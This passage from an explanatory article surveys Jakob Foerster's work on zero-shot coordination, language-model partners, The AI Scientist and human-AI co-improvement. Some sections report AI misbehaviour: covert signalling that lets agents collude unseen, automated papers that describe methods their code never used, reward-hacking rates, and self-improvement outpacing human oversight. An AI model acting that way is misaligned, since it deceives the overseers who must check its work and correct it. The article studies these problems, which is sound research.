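| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
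| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents used different network designs, so their row is only a rough comparison. The level 1 result shows that a team can score nearly 21 out of 25 even without any conventions. Adding conventions back raises the score by about three points.

However, the higher levels don't reproduce everything people do. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, calculated how often each play should fail if the player knew only the literal content of the hints. Players who use conventions fail less often than that. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for level 1, 21.7 for level 5 and 26.2 for people in 425 online games. Much of the gap between people and level 5 comes from hints that point to a card other than the ones they name, which no level learned to use. These people belong to a community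 that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players may differ less. Level 5 still outscored the average human game, 24.16 to 18.52, so a team of machines can do very well without people's extra conventions, although they matter for playing with people.

### What must developers agree on?

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which is easy to write for Hanabi's colours but not obvious for a road junction or a kitchen. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) shows that agents can learn, purely from interaction, which relabellings leave a policy's expected reward unchanged. These include the exact symmetries and others, and using them improved coordination more than using the exact symmetries alone. The method still depends heavily on which policies the agents learn the relabellings from.

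Off-belief learning needs no such list, but it is not a general solution either, because it fails in the lever game. It stops agents from reading meanings into past moves, and in the lever game there are none to interpret, since both players choose once, at the same time. The method is then identical to self-play, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge for a similar game.

Foerster helped to identify a deeper problem with other-play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2021) gave the first formal definition of zero-shot coordination. In this definition, each developer receives the same game with randomly changed labels, trains a policy with the agreed method, and sends one agent to play. Hu and colleagues had argued that other-play was the best possible method for this setting, but their proof assumed that only one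 policy maximises other-play's objective.

Treutlein and colleagues found a counterexample with two levers and two rounds. The players gain a point for each match and lose one for each mismatch, and each sees the other's choice after the first round. In that round they can only choose at random. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. Other-play rates these two policies equally, and each policy earns half a point on average. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch after matching in the first round, and they lose half a point on average.

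The group's remedy was a tie-breaking rule. Each developer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with the same randomly generated neural network, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Treutlein and colleagues proved that a version of this rule is optimal under their definition, but then argued that the definition must be wrong, because sharing a random network is itself an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. They suggested that developers should share only high-level ideas, not code or random seeds, but admitted that nobody can yet precisely distinguish high-level ideas from implementation details.

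### Partners who are people

People don't run the agent's training algorithm, so good cross-play scores may be a poor guide to how well an agent will work with them. Hu and colleagues treat cross-play as an easy first filter, since a method whose own runs cannot cooperate with each other is unlikely to do better with people. An agent can still do well in cross-play and poorly with people. The self-play agent that averaged 9.15 with the board game club had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

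The obvious alternative is to learn from human games after all. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, did this with about 240,000 games from the site Board Game Arena. Foerster was again a co-author. They first trained a network to imitate the players, then improved it with a search that chooses action a with probability

P(a) ∝ π_human(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

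Q(a) is the score that the search predicts after action a. A smaller λ lets the agent depart further from human habits to get a better score. The group varied λ to simulate players of different strengths, then trained an agent to play well with all of them, with a mild penalty for moves that people would rarely make. During real games the agent searches again, which helps it avoid disastrous moves when a partner does something unexpected.

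Fifty-six volunteers of mixed ability each played with this agent, with a simpler agent trained against a human clone, and with a human expert, without knowing which was which. They averaged 17.18 points with this agent, 16.73 with the simpler one and 14.54 with the human expert. The standard errors were between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so the difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance. Expert volunteers did best with the human expert, scoring 23.14 compared with 19.29 with this agent, probably because experts know the same published conventions. These games used the usual rule that three wrong plays reduce the score to zero, so their averages can't be compared with the 15.75 from 2020.

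*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) made such tests cheaper and easier to repeat. Foerster's lab built artificial partners from over 100,000 two-player games and kept them on its own server so that nobody could train against them. Entrants get only a small set of human games and must register before a single run of 1,000 games. Off-belief learning at level 4, which uses no human data, came first with 21.04. An agent trained against a clone built from the small dataset scored 19.41, other-play 13.91 and ordinary self-play 10.16. An agent trained against a clone built from the full dataset reached 22.59, but the test partners came from the same data. Human data seems to help if there is enough of it, and off-belief learning looks better when there isn't. The test partners are imitations, and Dizdarević and colleagues say the partners still need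 to be checked in games with real people.

Tuning methods to Hanabi alone could also mislead researchers. A popular alternative was Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare dishes in a small kitchen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, showed that agents in this game often failed with strangers because a partner moved slightly differently and led them into situations they had never seen. In one kitchen, self-play agents scored 163 with their own partners and 59 with others. Starting the training games from a wider range of situations raised the score with strangers to 140, though the agents still never trained with them.

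Their new version hides the recipe from one cook, so the two have to communicate. In one kitchen, other-play agents scored 122 with their own partners but only 4 with strangers. Some kitchens offer no safe way to signal the recipe, so the cooks must try something, see whether the delivery succeeds, and settle on a convention during the game. None of the methods tested did this well, although people often can. "Off-Belief Learning" had already listed this among the abilities its method lacks.

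### Language models as partners

Language models also have trouble with unfamiliar partners, even though they already share human language and can read the rules. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, averaged only 5.43 with the artificial Hanabi partners, and 9.91 after it received a description of their conventions. In three-player games it scored 14.62, higher than every other entrant, though off-belief learning did not take part. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small open model caught up with strong proprietary reasoning models after being fine-tuned on Hanabi data.

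In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), including Foerster, had newer models play the cat-and-dog game and told them that their partners were independently developed. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have got by removing the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any meaning for the light was arbitrary, but used it to signal "cat" to avoid losing points by removing the wall. GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural reading and guessed wrong.

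Greater general ability did not reliably help. Qwen3-14B, a small model, usually chose the safe policy, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light whichever animal it saw. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. Translating the rules into German changed some models' choices, although the payoffs stayed the same.

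Hayler and colleagues propose giving every agent the same short text of general principles for coordination. With such a text, the models consistently removed the wall and collected their 5 points. Like a shared training method, the text requires agreement in advance, so competing companies would have to adopt compatible versions. That should still be easier than persuading them to train their models the same way.

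### Could the method prevent covert signalling?

The private conventions that make agents bad partners for strangers could also let them communicate without people noticing. Foerster told TalkRL in 2023 that it would be bizarre if a fleet of cars trained in simulation turned out to be gossiping about us through their indicators. He suggested that "something like" off-belief learning might one day ensure that language models use messages to one another in their literal sense. A message about raising GDP by 5% could then not be code for a plot, which would remove one means of collusion. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) describes covert signalling as a recent research interest, especially in language models trained together by reinforcement learning, where it may arise incidentally.

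Nobody appears to have published a test of Foerster's proposal. Moving the method from Hanabi to language would not be simple, because Hanabi's rules guarantee that a card called red is red, while no rule guarantees that an English sentence is true. If an agent treated every message as if a random speaker had produced it, it would learn nothing from the messages, just as the off-belief agent ignores the light. Developers would need a different starting policy, perhaps a trusted model that uses words with their ordinary meanings, and would train agents to read each message as if that model had written it.

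Even then, the protection would cover only agents trained in this way, and language models may already share habits from earlier training. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro understood each other's use of the light without any training on the game. But such habits are not yet a reliable way to communicate. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it almost entirely stopped removing the wall and switched on the light for both cats and dogs, so the light gave its partner no information.

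## The AI Scientist and the case for keeping people in AI research

Foerster and his colleagues designed LOLA, other-play and off-belief learning by hand. Over the same years, they looked for ways to automate more of the design work.

This work depended on faster simulation. Reinforcement learning programs used to run the simulated world on the main processor and the agent's neural network on a graphics processor, and passing data between the two was slow. Newer software such as JAX can run both on the graphics processor. Foerster told Cashin-Garbutt that academic labs could now run experiments about 1,000 times faster, so they need only a few processors to answer questions that once required a data centre.

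Searching for learning algorithms becomes practical when each experiment takes little compute. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Foerster and several colleagues had a computer search for a better rule for updating policies. For DiscoPOP (2024), they and others used a language model for the search. It wrote an objective for training other language models on human preferences, received a test score, and then proposed another objective.

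People still chose the question and wrote the paper. The AI Scientist automates those jobs too.

### How The AI Scientist works

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed The AI Scientist with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. They released one version in August 2024 and another in April 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes both. Chris Lu, who also led the work on M-FOS, built the first working system. Foerster was a co-author but not the main designer, and the paper lists his contribution as "advice, feedback and writing".

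A language model first proposes ideas in a field the user chooses. Each idea has a hypothesis, a plan for experiments, and the model's own scores for how interesting, new and feasible it is. The program then searches a database of published papers and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.

The two versions run experiments differently. The 2024 version needs a person to supply working code, such as a script that trains a small network on Shakespeare. A coding assistant modifies the script, runs up to five experiments in sequence, and tries up to four times to fix each one that crashes.

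The 2025 version writes its own code and explores a tree of experiments. It marks an experiment as buggy if it crashes or if a model that inspects the plots finds them misleading. It then repairs buggy experiments or builds on promising ones, several at a time. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which matter. The best experiment from each stage becomes the starting point for the next.

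A language model then writes the paper from its notes and plots, and spends up to 20 rounds searching for literature to cite. An automated reviewer built on OpenAI's o4-mini writes five reviews of the finished PDF and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. The 2025 version takes from several hours to more than 15 hours to produce a paper.

### The workshop test

Lu and colleagues tested the 2025 version by submitting three papers it had generated to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones.

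One of the three papers, a negative result about a method for helping networks generalise, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed in advance, so the organisers never made a final decision on it. They told the team they would very probably have accepted it, but Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could still have turned it down.

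Nobody edited the papers, but people picked the most promising outputs at each stage, chose which papers to submit, and checked that the code ran and did what the paper described. Even so, two of the three papers failed at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, which is a poor record. The main conference accepts 32%, and the team's researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for it.

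### Can a program judge the papers?

Lu and colleagues wanted to evaluate far more papers than human reviewers could read, so they used an automated reviewer and tested it against ICLR's real decisions. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject. The reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an experiment at another conference, where two committees independently reviewed the same submissions.

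The automated reviewer and human reviewers score equally but make opposite mistakes. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. It rejected 17% of the papers the conference had accepted, compared with 52% for human reviewers. A reviewer this lenient is poorly suited to screening out large numbers of weak papers.

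The language model that graded The AI Scientist's papers may still be good enough to rank them. When Lu and colleagues ran the system with language models released between 2023 and 2025, the papers written with newer models scored steadily higher. Scores also rose when the system could run more experiments per paper. These results are the main grounds for expecting the system to improve, although the grader may have rewarded more polished writing.

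### What critics found

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the 2024 version on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Coding errors kept the experiments for five of its twelve ideas from running. In another experiment, the program was supposed to compare four values of a setting but left it at 2 throughout, so the results were meaningless. Its novelty check was also weak and accepted micro-batching, a long-established training technique, as a new idea. Beel and colleagues concluded that the system could not critically assess its own results.

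The 2025 version fixed many of the crashes, but it still had faults that are harder to notice. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares it with a rival system called SAGE on twelve topics, gives examples of papers that described methods their code had not used. One paper described a pipeline of standard particle-physics simulators, but its code fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself. SAGE's papers had similar faults. A reviewer who reads only the PDF, as The AI Scientist's automated reviewer does, would have little chance of catching these faults.

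Lu and colleagues also warn that people could use such systems to overwhelm peer review, inflate their credentials, take others' ideas without credit or run dangerous experiments, and that scientists could lose their jobs. Sakana AI watermarks its generated papers and recommends that others do the same, but this only helps with people who are willing to be identified.

The underlying models have improved a great deal since these tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR found that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Inventing something new is still much harder for them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported that two models tried to match a recent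 training method developed by people, which they had not seen, and the better one achieved 15% of the method's gain. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

### The argument for co-improvement

In December 2025, while *Nature* was still considering the paper on The AI Scientist, Foerster and Jason Weston, a colleague at Meta, argued for a different goal in a position paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025). They contend that AI that improves itself without people is neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence.

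Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people eventually at every measurable task, but say it has not yet done so in AI research. For now, people and AI are good at different things, so a team of both should make faster progress than either alone. Past breakthroughs usually combined new data with a new method, as when the AlexNet neural network was trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. Researchers went through many dead ends to find these combinations. Weston and Foerster think AI built to collaborate would help people find the next ones sooner.

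Weston and Foerster argue that keeping people in AI research is safer because an autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI", which could leave out what people need. If people take part in every round of research, they can see where it is going and change its direction. Weston and Foerster also hope that teams of people and AI will solve safety problems directly, perhaps by developing enough theory to build provably safe AI.

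They want developers to treat collaboration as a skill to train. They propose building benchmarks and training data for each part of research, from choosing a problem to analysing errors. AI became better at coding after companies did the same for coding. In some of the work, AI would structure a debate among several people and look for consensus. They also want researchers to become more capable along with the AI, which they call "co-superintelligence".

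Weston and Foerster cite The AI Scientist as an example of the approach they want to move away from. In their view, full automation speeds up the production of papers, while co-improvement aims at better research. The criticisms of The AI Scientist support this distinction, since a knowledgeable colleague would have noticed its worst faults. Foerster's two positions are compatible, because one can show that automation is possible and still prefer another goal. But the *Nature* paper, which he co-authored, describes the progress that automation could bring much more favorably than the position paper does.

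The position paper contains no experiments. It also concedes that successful co-improvement would probably end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Co-improvement would therefore give people more influence along the way, but it wouldn't settle what happens afterwards.

### Are people still an advantage?

Some evidence supports the claim that developers can train collaboration directly. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which endorses co-improvement, presents a method for training agents on tasks where a simulated user clarifies a request, gives feedback and changes the requirements. Agents trained this way did significantly better on algorithm and software problems than agents trained with other methods. Weston and Foerster's argument about speed requires that a person and an AI together do better research than an AI alone, which the experiments did not test.

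The strongest evidence against them comes from work that a computer can score. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used one research agent to rewrite the code of another. The system tested each new version on a set of AI research tasks and kept it only if its score on hidden data rose. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' version.

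Comparing eight days with two years is not fair, however, because the engineers' agent proposed the rewrites. People had also chosen the tasks and the scoring, and the program changed only the code around the language models, not the models themselves. Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether the gains would compound by having an improved agent propose the next rewrites. Over three runs each, the improved agent's final score averaged 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the engineers' agent, so there is no sign yet of accelerating self-improvement.

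But people can lose their advantage in speed before AI matches them in quality. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes this point about its own experiments, in which human researchers were stronger but AI found better learning algorithms by searching tirelessly through more possibilities than people could. Srikanth and colleagues' run would have taken much longer than eight days if a person had needed to study all 99 rewrites. People still seem to matter most where no automatic score exists, as in the questions that Kirgis and colleagues used. So the case for co-improvement as the fastest route is reasonable today for open-ended research, but it already looks doubtful for work with a clear numerical target, and it will weaken further as AI improves.

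### Does faster research reduce risk?

Weston and Foerster argue that many of today's harms occur because models are not capable enough. They think jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules, works because the model does not "understand" what is happening. If so, more capable models would be safer, at least in this respect.

Greater ability can also create new failures. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) cites research showing that models can reason their way out of their safety training after they learn to reason better. He does not discuss the co-improvement paper, but he tests several of its assumptions. He agrees that people need to stay involved, and he considers fully automated alignment research almost a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does it would be the last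 alignment work people ever did.

He doubts that people will be able to stay involved, though. If self-improvement takes off, it may become too fast or too complicated for people to follow, and they may approve each step only because the AI argues that it is safe. Judges already tend to defer to simple software that labels a defendant high-risk, and a much more capable AI would be harder to overrule. Srikanth and colleagues' final agent is an early example, so complex that its developers cannot tell which parts make it work.

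The final agent's behaviour did improve in one way, as it reward hacked less often on a separate set of programming tasks. Its rate was 32%, compared with 55% for the agent it started from and 39% for the engineers' version. An autonomous loop does not have to make agents less honest. However, there were only 38 test cases, so the final agent and the engineers' version differed by about three cases.

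Competition between labs is a further problem. Conitzer imagines two parties who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a party a benefit of 1, but each process started causes expected damage r to both parties. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, and if neither starts, each gets 0. Starting changes a party's own result by 1 − r whatever the other does, so both will start if r is below 1. If r is also above ½, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would have been better off if neither had started.

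The game changes if a second process adds no risk, for example because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. With r = 1.5, neither party would start alone, but each would start if it expected the other to, since holding back would not reduce the risk. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours lighting candles in a house that may be highly flammable. It is an equilibrium for both parties to hold back, and also for both to start. Foerster's early work dealt with the same problem of equilibrium selection.

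If keeping people involved is faster, as Weston and Foerster claim, every lab has a selfish reason to do it. If it becomes slower, a lab that leaves people out gains an advantage, and co-improvement will last only if labs can agree on it and trust one another to keep to the agreement. Weston and Foerster do not explain how labs would do that.

### Open science and its limits

Foerster has responded to the danger of powerful AI by sharing research. He told Cashin-Garbutt in January 2025 that his lab would open-source everything, so that people who defend computer systems could study the same methods as those who attack them. He called drawing on the collective intelligence of many scientists in this way "the only hope I have for AI safety in the long term".

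He also objects to closed companies on political grounds. He said he was "not a big fan" of the power accumulating in them and wanted his team at Meta to leapfrog their work. A month later he again argued for open-source, decentralised AI, this time on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, according to the episode page for *Prof. Jakob Foerster* (2025).

Attackers can read published work too. Foerster conceded that somebody could use his lab's algorithms for "nefarious purposes", but said that they only solve the tasks they are trained on, unlike powerful generative AI. That is a fair defence of a program that plays Hanabi, but much less reassuring for an automated researcher that chooses its own experiments, and the code for both versions of The AI Scientist is public. Openness helps defenders only if they can fix weaknesses before others exploit them, and nobody can recall a powerful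 model once people have downloaded it.

The position paper is more cautious than the interview. Weston and Foerster say that companies should not use fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real concern is competition. But they accept "managed openness" where it is needed to prevent harm to society. They do not say who would decide what to withhold and when, which is the hardest part of any such policy.

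### BOLD

Foerster can now try these ideas on a larger scale. BOLD, the lab he directs, has £30 million of government funding over six years (Ntumba, *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, 2026). He argues that Britain cannot outspend the largest technology companies and should look for fundamentally different ways to build AI.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* describes a programme with three pillars. "Beyond backpropagation" will look for alternatives to the standard method of training neural networks, to save computing power, memory and energy. "Embodied learning" concerns robots that must learn from little data using their onboard computers. "Human-centric learning and discovery", the pillar closest to co-improvement, will train AI to work with people, including as "co-scientists" that help research teams generate ideas and test hypotheses.

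BOLD plans to release its training software, model weights and benchmarks, and to explore ways for individuals and organisations to help shape AI systems instead of relying on models trained privately. The University of Oxford presents this openness partly as an invitation to outside scrutiny. The lab intends to start with 12 research fellows and 18 doctoral students, and its partners include the chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD.

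Most of BOLD's funding is still conditional. UKRI, the public body that funds the lab, says it will receive about £8 million at first, with the rest depending on an assessment in autumn 2026. UKRI does not appear to have published the outcome by early December.
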